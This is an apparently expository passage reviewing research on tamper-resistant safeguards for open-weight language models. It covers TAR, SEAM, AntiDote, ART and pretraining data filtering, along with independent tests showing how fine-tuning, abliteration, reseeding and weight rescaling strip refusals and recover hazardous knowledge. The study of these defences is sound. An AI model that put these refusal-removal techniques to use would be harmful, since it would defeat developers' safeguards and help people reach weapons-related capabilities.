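The backbone's own refusals remain when CLEAR is left out, so someone who wanted to remove them too would have to fine-tune the model or disable them another way.

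The difference in effort nearly disappears for anyone who downloads a ready-made adapter that removes refusal.

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a practical defence can only make the process more burdensome. The *Badllama 3* run on Llama 3 8B cost less than $0.50 in computing, so a defence that made it a hundred times as expensive would still leave the cost below $50.

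## Training models to resist tampering, and independent tests

Developers usually judge safety training by how the finished model behaves, not by how it would behave after someone else trained it further. Several research teams have tried to make models keep their safety behavior through such training. Three of their methods, TAR, SEAM and AntiDote, did well in their creators' own tests. In independent tests, TAR and SEAM gave much weaker protection, and TAR badly damaged models' general abilities.

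### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. They fine-tune a copy of it for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and measure how harmful the copy has become. Then they adjust the original model so that the same attack should do less harm, and repeat the cycle up to 750 times with different attacks. The training minimises:

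loss = λ₁ × average H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. H measures how harmful the attacked model is, R measures damage to the original model's ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would carry through 64 steps of training would take too much computing power. Suppose an attack lowers one weight from 2.0 to 1.4, and the attacked model would be less harmful if that weight were 1.5. TAR then raises the original weight to 2.1, assuming the same attack will lower it by 0.6 again. A real attack may shift the weight by a different amount when it starts from different weights.

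The choice of H made a large difference. An older approach rewards the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the error rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by maximising entropy, training the attacked model to spread its predictions about hazardous text evenly over all possible tokens. The simulated attacks then made little progress at any of the 64 steps.

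Their main experiments tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured that knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. They then attacked the model with up to 26 versions of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long:

| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge with TAR |
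|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR scored 35.2% on biosecurity after the attacks, a big improvement over four other methods in the same comparison, which scored 61 to 66%. But it also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

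The average after attack also does not show how uneven the protection was, which matters because an attacker needs only one attack that works. In biosecurity, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, but six raised it above 50%, and the most effective reached 68%, almost as high as the undefended model.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

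### Repeating the attacks on TAR

Qi and colleagues tested the biosecurity model published by TAR's developers, repeating three of the developers' attacks with the original code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which control chance details such as the order of the training examples. In the developers' tests, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had partly succeeded, restoring accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60% accuracy.

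*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), an MIT thesis, reports the same inconsistency. TAR resisted tampering better than no safeguard, but an attack that failed from one random starting point could succeed from another. A defence like this mostly forces the attacker to repeat the attack. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, the attacker needs five runs on average, and ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success.

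Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks failed. In those runs, the training error jumped in the first few steps, and the weights probably changed so sharply that the model broke. Attacks that avoided this instability recovered the knowledge much more reliably. This looks like the weakness TAR's developers had tried to avoid by choosing entropy.

The hazardous knowledge was probably still in the model. Fine-tuning on the texts that the developers had wanted the model to remember also restored most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions, though those texts should not have taught it anything hazardous. Qi and colleagues raised the accuracy of an earlier version of the TAR model from about 25% to more than 45% without further training, by putting the same questions in the model's usual chat format and reading its full answers. The developers' updated version no longer had this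 problem, but it was oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a published TAR model in *TamperBench*. TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, from 0.88 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct to about 0.76. But it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack, from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Failures to give answers in the requested format accounted for 0.08 of this 0.27 drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. As with the small models in the same tests, some of the drop in the StrongREJECT score may therefore reflect worse answers rather than more refusals.

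They also applied TAR themselves to three models. The average score after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not improve on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B.

Most tests measure a model only before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured it every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combined safety with general ability:

score at step t = (1 − accuracy on hazardous biology) × accuracy on general tests

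A model's overall score depends on the whole attack, so a safeguard that holds for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50. TAR ranked last of 11 models with 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161, which would also be last). An undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316.

TAR averaged 0.917 on safety and 0.144 on general ability, whereas a model that guessed on four-option questions would score about 0.75 and 0.25. The TAR model therefore answered both hazardous and ordinary questions less accurately than guessing would. It probably often failed to give a valid answer, in which case its high safety score is poor evidence about what it knows.

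The defended model that scored highest in Dahlgren and Muhamed's tests was trained with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while it learns to behave safely. It scored 0.321, barely above the undefended model. That difference means little, because each test had only 100 questions and the defended model was built on Llama 3 while the undefended one was built on Llama 3.1.

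### Making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe a method called SEAM that lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but tries to make it ruin the model. (Henderson and colleagues had proposed self-destructing models in 2023, for smaller networks.) The method works on gradients. A gradient records, for every weight, how fast the training error rises as that weight increases, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful answers, g_h, with the gradient for ordinary helpful answers, g_b:

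similarity = (g_h · g_b) / (|g_h| × |g_b|)

Training pushes this number towards −1, where the two gradients point in opposite directions, so a step that makes harmful answers more likely also makes ordinary answers worse. To a first approximation, a harmful training step of size η changes the error on ordinary text by −η × (g_h · g_b). If g_h is (3, 4) and g_b is (−3, −4), the product is −25, and a step of size 0.01 raises the ordinary error by 0.25.

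A few such steps might not do enough damage, so SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers. An attacker then has to take more steps, each of which damages the model further. SEAM trains on refusals at the same time. Without them, the model's general ability fell close to guessing. When Wang and colleagues left out the opposing gradients instead, attacks hardly affected general ability, so the collapse under attack seems to come from those gradients. Including them also roughly tripled the training time.

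SEAM reduced general ability only slightly in its developers' tests. Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks such as classifying news stories. Under the strongest harmful fine-tuning, the average dropped below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. No attack in their main comparison compromised the SEAM model. In another experiment, they attacked it using kinds of harm that SEAM's training had left out. The gentlest attack narrowly met their definition, with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. That harmfulness score was still lower than the undefended model's 27.1% under the same attack. Under stronger attacks, the undefended model reached nearly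 80%, while the SEAM model stayed below 2%.

The obvious way around SEAM is to train on useful and harmful examples together, so that the useful ones repair the damage. With 20% harmful data, the SEAM model kept its general ability, at 50.8%, but its harmfulness score was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. This is good protection, though the score is only just under the 10% threshold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more targeted attacks might get around SEAM, and they did not test it on very large models.

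In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own version of SEAM on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got a much weaker result. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded on 73.4% of BeaverTails prompts, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model and 50.4% with TAR. SEAM aims to destroy the model's abilities when it undergoes harmful fine-tuning, and the success rate alone does not measure whether that happened.

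TamperBench limits how much ability an attacked model can lose, so it is a better test of the general idea. Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM, but they tested SDD, another defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning produce a poor model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, models defended with SDD had average harmfulness scores after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended models' scores. They evidently found attacks that removed refusal without triggering much self-destruction.

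### Training against generated adapters

Simulating attacks by running them, as TAR does, is slow. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, use a hypernetwork instead, as HyperSafe does for repairs. It takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt and produces a LoRA adapter designed to make the model comply. The aim is to find weights θ that solve:

minimise over θ: the largest harm(A(θ)) over all attacks A, with loss of ability ≤ ε

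A(θ) is the model after attack A, and ε is the largest loss of ability the developer will accept. Nobody can try every possible attack, so the hypernetwork's adapters stand in for the worst one.

The hypernetwork and the model train in turns. The hypernetwork learns to produce more damaging adapters while the model stays fixed. The model then trains with a hostile adapter attached, learning to prefer a safe answer over a harmful one. It trains on ordinary tasks with the adapter removed, so that the attack does not distort what it learns from them. The model's own changes are also stored in a LoRA adapter, which a developer would have to merge into the weights before release.

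Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. With AntiDote, 5.1 to 9.8% of the responses to their test prompts were harmful, compared with 31.5 to 44.2% after standard training and 24.1 to 33.0% with TAR. They report a loss of less than 0.5% on tests of general ability. On four tasks, accuracy averaged 66.4% with AntiDote and 66.2% with standard training, but they measured accuracy after fine-tuning the models on the same tasks, so it is weaker evidence of the released models' abilities.

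Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Kuo and colleagues tested AntiDote, but results for an earlier defence, Booster, give an indirect reason for caution. Booster looks for weights from which harmful training makes slow progress. It did nearly as well as AntiDote in the AntiDote experiments, with 8.1 to 13.5% harmful responses, but in TamperBench it barely helped against full-strength attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B.

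Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings for this attack, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07. When they attacked the tuned models at full strength, every score was at least 0.82. AntiDote's good results on data that is 20% harmful therefore don't show how it would do against someone who uses only harmful data and searches for the best settings.

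### Tampering that needs no training

TAR, SEAM and AntiDote focus on attacks that use training or an adapter. Removing a refusal direction (abliteration) involves neither. SEAM's opposing gradients offer no obvious protection against it because the attacker never trains the model.

In the main experiment by Kuo and colleagues, tampering that involved no training raised the attack success rate on BeaverTails from 13% to 85% for the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The rate rose from 2% to 73% with the SEAM defense and from 5% to 26% with TAR. They counted a prompt as a success if any of many variations of the tampering worked on it, which makes the attack look stronger than it would be with a single edited model. With one variation chosen in advance, the rates after tampering were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

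TAR's better result again came with a large loss of general knowledge. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model.

Kuo and colleagues propose a further defence called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. At each training step they find the layer where removing the refusal direction does most to bring back harmful answers. They remove it there temporarily, then adjust the weights so that the altered model becomes less likely to give such answers. Developers can use ART alone or add it to SEAM or TAR. In a second experiment with the same Llama model, the success rates on BeaverTails were:

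| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Tampering without training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART recovered part of the lost protection, but most prompts still got harmful answers. Used alone, it gave no protection against fine-tuning. The table also shows TAR doing much worse against tampering that involves no training than it did in the main experiment, 83% instead of 26%, even though the researchers and base model were the same. Any single figure for TAR therefore depends heavily on how researchers train and test it.

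ART's side effects varied too. On a small Gemma model, ART alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, but adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, the 2026 ICML study, found similar results. It tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The study attacked them by combining hostile instructions with a pre-written start to the answer, and by removing refusal directions. Harmful responses increased substantially, including in models whose safeguards were meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. The study recommends testing prompts, internal activations and weights before release.

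### Why developers' results look better

TAR fits a wider pattern that Casper and colleagues found, in which developers report resistance to thousands of examples while independent tests support several hundred steps. Some of that gap could come from the units, because the number of examples is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size. Training on 10,000 examples takes 2,500 steps in batches of 4 but only about 156 in batches of 64, so a defence that withstands 10,000 examples in large batches might not beat the independent figure. The units cannot explain the gap for TAR, because both results were reported in steps. Its developers first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps (the later conference paper claims hundreds), and Qi and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous knowledge within 1,000.

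A more important reason is that developers train against a narrow set of attacks and then test against similar ones. In the first version of the TAR paper, 20 of the 28 biosecurity test attacks used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with different settings. Tamirisa and colleagues added attacks that had broken earlier versions of their method, and they acknowledge that TAR remained weaker against LoRA and some unfamiliar settings. They expect that developers can patch such weaknesses, but developers can only patch those found before release, and attackers can keep searching the released model for years.

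Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider variety of attacks might give more general resistance. They also raise the possibility that training after pretraining can never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

Small details of a test can also decide its result. RepNoise, another defence, pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software presented the examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order and ran each attack five times, the worst results at two of the three training speeds were almost as bad as for the undefended model. Fine-tuning with standard training software broke the defence even more consistently. Fine-tuning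 on 100 harmless examples also broke it, largely restoring the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

Reporting an average adds to the problem, because an attacker would keep only the best result.

Finally, some defences look good because nobody has checked what else they damaged. When Hossain and colleagues applied two defences called CTRL and T-Vaccine to Llama models, MMLU-Pro scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 before any attack. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so this is about what guessing would score. After malicious attacks, the models still complied with harmful requests, with an average StrongREJECT score of at least 0.70.

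Hossain and colleagues used the default settings from each defence's original paper. Better settings reduced the damage in some cases, so their results may understate what these methods could achieve. An independent test with imperfect settings is still more informative than no test, and such tests remain rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. They warn that the lack of common tests gives developers a reason to build superficial safeguards that score well.

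### Raising the cost without stopping every attacker

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to last forever to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with a limited computing budget, because someone willing to spend a large share of the original training cost could train a model without safeguards. On this view, a defence succeeds if it makes tampering too expensive or unreliable for most people who would attempt it. Qi and colleagues accept that current defences may make attacks harder in some cases, but they object to broad claims of durability.

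The reply is sound in principle, but existing defences add very little to the cost of an attack. Repeating an attack five times is still cheap when each run costs as little as the one on Llama 3 8B did, and once someone publishes the result, nobody else has to repeat it.

Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money, since bypassing TAR took some understanding of why it worked. AI is likely to weaken that obstacle too. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once an attacker has a model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance is largely a matter of cost. The post acknowledges that safeguards are improving but calls the remaining barriers "frighteningly low".

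With TAR, every user gets a model that has lost more than half its MMLU-Pro score, while an attacker only has to do a few extra runs. I doubt that any developer competing for users would accept this. SEAM's much smaller loss of ability would be easier to justify if its resistance held up in independent tests.

The case for these defences is stronger when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data. A company doing this won't repeat the process until refusal breaks, so even modest resistance could help. CRL, which trains a model to keep its activations on harmful and harmless requests apart, made no difference to the average score after malicious attacks in *TamperBench*. After harmless fine-tuning, however, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. The defended model's MMLU-Pro score before fine-tuning was still about 0.45.

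## Filtering the training data and the dispute over what it protects

Fine-tuning quickly restores harmful answers when a model still has the knowledge that safety training taught it to withhold. If developers filter that knowledge out of the pretraining data, an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which is harder. A 2025 study provides the main evidence that teaching the subject takes much longer than restoring compliance, but in October 2026 another group disputed what the study had measured.

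### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The main versions differed only in which documents the researchers had removed. This makes the effect of filtering much easier to isolate than in a commercial model, because companies rarely publish an unfiltered version for comparison.

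The filter targeted biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in, the researchers used the subjects covered by the biosecurity part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that TAR's developers also used. They had a language model extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from thousands of papers on these subjects. A word search then flagged every training document that contained two or more of the terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then determined which of the flagged documents to remove.

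The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards every document the word search flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which contains more instructional and specialist text. The "weak" filter filters the main phase the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

Both filters probably removed a lot of harmless text. The loosest version, which used a much less cautious classifier, removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase. Removing whole documents contributes to the loss of harmless text because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens.

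Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors. A faulty filter is a bigger risk for a developer than the added computation. Casper and colleagues note that developers may not discover the fault until the end of a long training run, and might then have to train the model again.

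### What the filtered models knew

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, so a model can do well on them without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They added a second test of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

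| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

On the second test, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. Both filtered models stayed about ten points above guessing on multiple choice, because of either remaining knowledge or remaining shortcuts. General ability hardly changed. Most of the weakly filtered model's advantage in the last column comes from one reading test, on which it scored 54% and the unfiltered model scored 47%.

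Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on the standard WMDP biosecurity test, and none of the models can compete with leading open models of the same size. They also never trained the models to follow instructions, so the results cover answering test questions but not helping someone in a conversation.

Before any tampering, filtering was not clearly better than circuit breaking, which is applied to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains LoRA adapters to scramble the activations that hazardous text produces while leaving other activations alone. It did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice but slightly worse when the model rated each answer separately. A developer who tested only the intact models would have little reason to filter, since circuit breaking does not require training a new model.

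### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The two approaches separated when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further. They fine-tuned them on papers about the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, training all the weights in some runs and a LoRA adapter in others. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and held out more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. By comparison, Casper and colleagues put the best results for other defences in independent tests at several hundred steps. (The *Deep Ignorance* figure comes from the developers of the filter.)

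The difference was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopaedia articles instead. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Harmless data can weaken a model's learned tendency to withhold an answer, but it cannot teach the model virology that the data does not contain.

Filtering did worse against one attack that altered the models' activations. This attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but failed when the models rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the models learned a general trick for multiple-choice questions from the attack. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the attack less effective.

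Resistance to 10,000 steps is large by the standards of the field, but training for that long takes few resources. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the models saw in training, and each run took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

Supporters of filtering expect good training text to be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing time. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly hazardous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. The need for such text distinguishes filtering from refusal training, which Qi and colleagues largely removed from Llama-2-7b-Chat with ten examples. But nobody knows how good the text has to be, and an attacker who found a suitable collection could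 share it or the retrained model.

Other studies suggest that filtering works beyond this one case. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, which developers usually release with open weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modelling viral proteins, without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models, which is encouraging because they might have been better at inferring the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

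Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on a filtered collection and, between ordinary training steps, added steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, making such a model match an unfiltered one took an attacker more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as it did with filtering alone. Medicine is only a stand-in here, and few users would want a model that had trouble learning it.

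O'Brien and colleagues were less successful when they used a language model to rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and added these versions to the final training phase. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

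### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They could read and reason about biology even though they had not memorised the facts in the abstracts.

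Circuit breaking helped here by making the models fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But an attacker with the weights can easily fine-tune a model and then supply the abstract, and this combination got good results from every model, including those with both data filtering and circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if the user can find the same documents with a search engine. This is persuasive when one abstract answers the question, but less so when an agent can find 50 papers, compare them and work out which method suits the user's equipment. Much of the help would then come from general abilities that the filter deliberately preserves.

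### Why identical models can learn at different speeds

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether the slow recovery in *Deep Ignorance* came from missing knowledge. They start from the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs.

Language models calculate how much each earlier word matters to the current one by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Making all the queries ten times larger and all the keys ten times smaller leaves every product the same, so the model's answers don't change. However, fine-tuning adjusts the weights for queries and keys separately, and the size of each adjustment depends on the size of the other set.

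Take a single query q and a single key k, and suppose that training tries to increase their product. A step of size 0.01 adds 0.01 × k to q and 0.01 × q to k:

- With q = 1 and k = 1, the step gives 1.01 × 1.01, so the product rises from 1 to about 1.02.
- With q = 10 and k = 0.1, the step gives 10.001 × 0.2, so the product rises from 1 to about 2.00.

The second version learns about 50 times as fast in this step, although the two versions' outputs were indistinguishable beforehand. Changing the second version into the first slows learning by the same factor. In a real network, faster learning does not always help the attacker, because too large a step can overshoot and damage the model.

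Rescaling requires no training or data, only one pass through the weights. An attacker can do it before fine-tuning, so the speed at which the published model learns may not indicate how quickly the attacker could retrain it.

### A model with no information that recovers in one step

Rosati and colleagues use this to rule out a certain kind of guarantee. A developer might hope to measure how much hazardous information is left in a model and calculate a minimum recovery time, the number of training steps an attacker would need. Such a certificate would have the form:

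B(information left at release) ≤ recovery time

They measure information as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Rescaling a model doesn't change this quantity, so B has to be the same for every rescaled version, and the recovery time it guarantees can be no longer than that of the version that recovers fastest.

That would still be useful if even the fastest version were slow. A model with one parameter shows that it need not be. The input x is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is equal to x, and the model's output is a × x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input and reveals nothing about the answer. For any input, the error is:

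error = ½ × (a − 1)²

At a = 0, the error is 0.5 and its slope, a − 1, is −1. A training step of size 1 moves a against the slope, from 0 to 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1. The error is now zero, and the model answers every question correctly. A certificate that covers all models with zero information must cover this one, so it cannot guarantee more than one step.

This model learns so fast because its input already contains the answer in a usable form, and it has to learn only one number to get from one to the other. A filtered language model could be in a similar position, though to a lesser degree. It may have learned nothing from the removed papers but a great deal from ordinary biology, which could make the removed material easy to learn.

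A small change to the example makes recovery impossible for the same attack. Let the output be a × b × x. With a = 0 and b = 1, one step of size 1 again teaches the model the right answer. With a = 0 and b = 0, the slope is zero for both parameters, so ordinary training never changes either of them. Both versions output 0 for every input and contain no information about the answer, so the amount of information does not predict whether recovery will be fast or slow. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering may still slow an attack for other reasons, but their result limits what a developer can guarantee.

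The order of training can also affect how quickly a model relearns harmful material. Suppose a model with one parameter, starting at 0, trains on one harmful example whose answer is +1 and three safe examples whose answer is 0, and each step moves the parameter halfway to the answer. If the harmful example comes last, the parameter ends at 0.5. If it comes first, the later steps shrink its effect from 0.5 to 0.0625. Both models hold the same information, because the harmful answer can be read from the parameter's sign, but the second starts further from that answer and takes longer to relearn it. In experiments with a small language model, recovery also tended to be faster when the target material had come later in training.

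Rosati and colleagues also tried rescaling on a very small language model after an unlearning procedure, which tries to remove something a finished model has learned. The procedure had made the model nearly unable to tell two categories of news apart. In a single run, retraining restored the ability in 280 steps without rescaling and 25 steps with it. A pretrained model that had never practised the news task took about 75 steps, while one with random weights had not succeeded after 1,000, so general knowledge of language can make a missing skill much easier to acquire.

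### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

To find out whether any of this matters in practice, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned two of the published *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They trained them on 1,173 of WMDP's biosecurity questions for 293 steps, and kept 100 other questions for testing. They then repeated the training after rescaling the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered model to learn more slowly:

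| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling the filtered model removed its whole disadvantage on the training questions and closed more than half of the gap on held-out questions, which fell from 14.7 percentage points to 6.0. In the last row, the unfiltered model looked at least as resistant to tampering as the filtered one, even though it had lost no knowledge. Tests of tamper resistance can therefore mislead, because a developer could make a defence look good just by publishing the weights in an inconvenient form.

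In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original results "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Their evidence does not support such a strong claim. They ran each condition only three times, always with plain gradient descent and the same learning rate. The remaining gap of 6.0 points on held-out questions is six questions out of 100, so it could be a real effect of filtering or chance. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

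The comparison is also lopsided because they sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but did not try to speed up the unfiltered one. An attacker would choose the fastest version of whichever model they had, so a fair test of filtering would compare the fastest version of each. If rescaling helped both equally, the original gap would return.

The two studies also trained the models on different material. O'Brien and colleagues used hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific text, while Rosati and colleagues used about a thousand test questions. Training on the questions may partly teach a model how to take the test. The full WMDP set includes questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed because models could guess the answers, and always picking the longest answer would score about as well on the full set as the unscaled filtered model did on the held-out questions.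 Some of the recovery after rescaling may therefore come from faster learning of shortcuts rather than of biology.

Even so, the original figure does not establish a minimum. O'Brien and colleagues said that other attacks would probably get more out of their models, and rescaling appears to take little compute. Repeating their 10,000-step experiment with rescaled models and their stricter tests would do most to settle the dispute. The overview by Casper and colleagues, whose first two authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, came out two months before the challenge, so it does not address it. The 20-fold gain that Glarou and Jaggi report also measures recovery under a particular attack, so it too needs to be checked with rescaled models.

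### Why technical knowledge takes longer to restore than willingness

Filtering has worked less well when developers used it to change a model's attitudes. Safety pretraining tries to build safe behaviour into a model from the start, partly by removing toxic and other harmful text from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two such experiments from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. In both, models trained on filtered data and then taught to refuse were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had seen the harmful text.

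O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on the models from Maini and colleagues. Filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and putting examples of compliance in the prompt could also bypass their safety training. In *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a safety-pretrained model gave more harmful responses after tampering that involved no training.

Maini et al. and Li et al. suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the *Deep Ignorance* models benefited from not being trained on hazardous biology. O'Brien et al. propose that the difference is between propensities and knowledge. Being rude or agreeing to a request takes no precise information, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text. A particular laboratory fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so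 a filter has a reasonable chance of catching them all.

This fits with how quickly fine-tuning removes refusal, since missing knowledge affects the whole answer and not just its opening words. Suppose a useful answer depends on ten separate facts. A model that gets each fact right 90% of the time gets all ten right about 35% of the time, while a model that gets each right 30% of the time gets all ten right about six times in a million. Removing refusal from both models would make the first a serious risk but hardly change the risk from the second.

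The distinction between knowledge and attitudes is too simple, because some knowledge is also hard to filter out. Casper and colleagues conclude from the available studies that the effects of filtering seem to last when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche topic. This is probably because the rest of the field stays in the training data, which gives the model most of what it needs to learn the missing topic. Rosati and colleagues also stress how much a model can learn from the material that remains, so the two sides of the dispute are closer on this point than they seem.

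The effectiveness of filtering also depends on how it is done. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one implementation ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reason is hard to determine because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking skills

Hacking ability is hard to filter out because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot provided an unusually direct test in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model built by further training its earlier Kimi K3. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general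 training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

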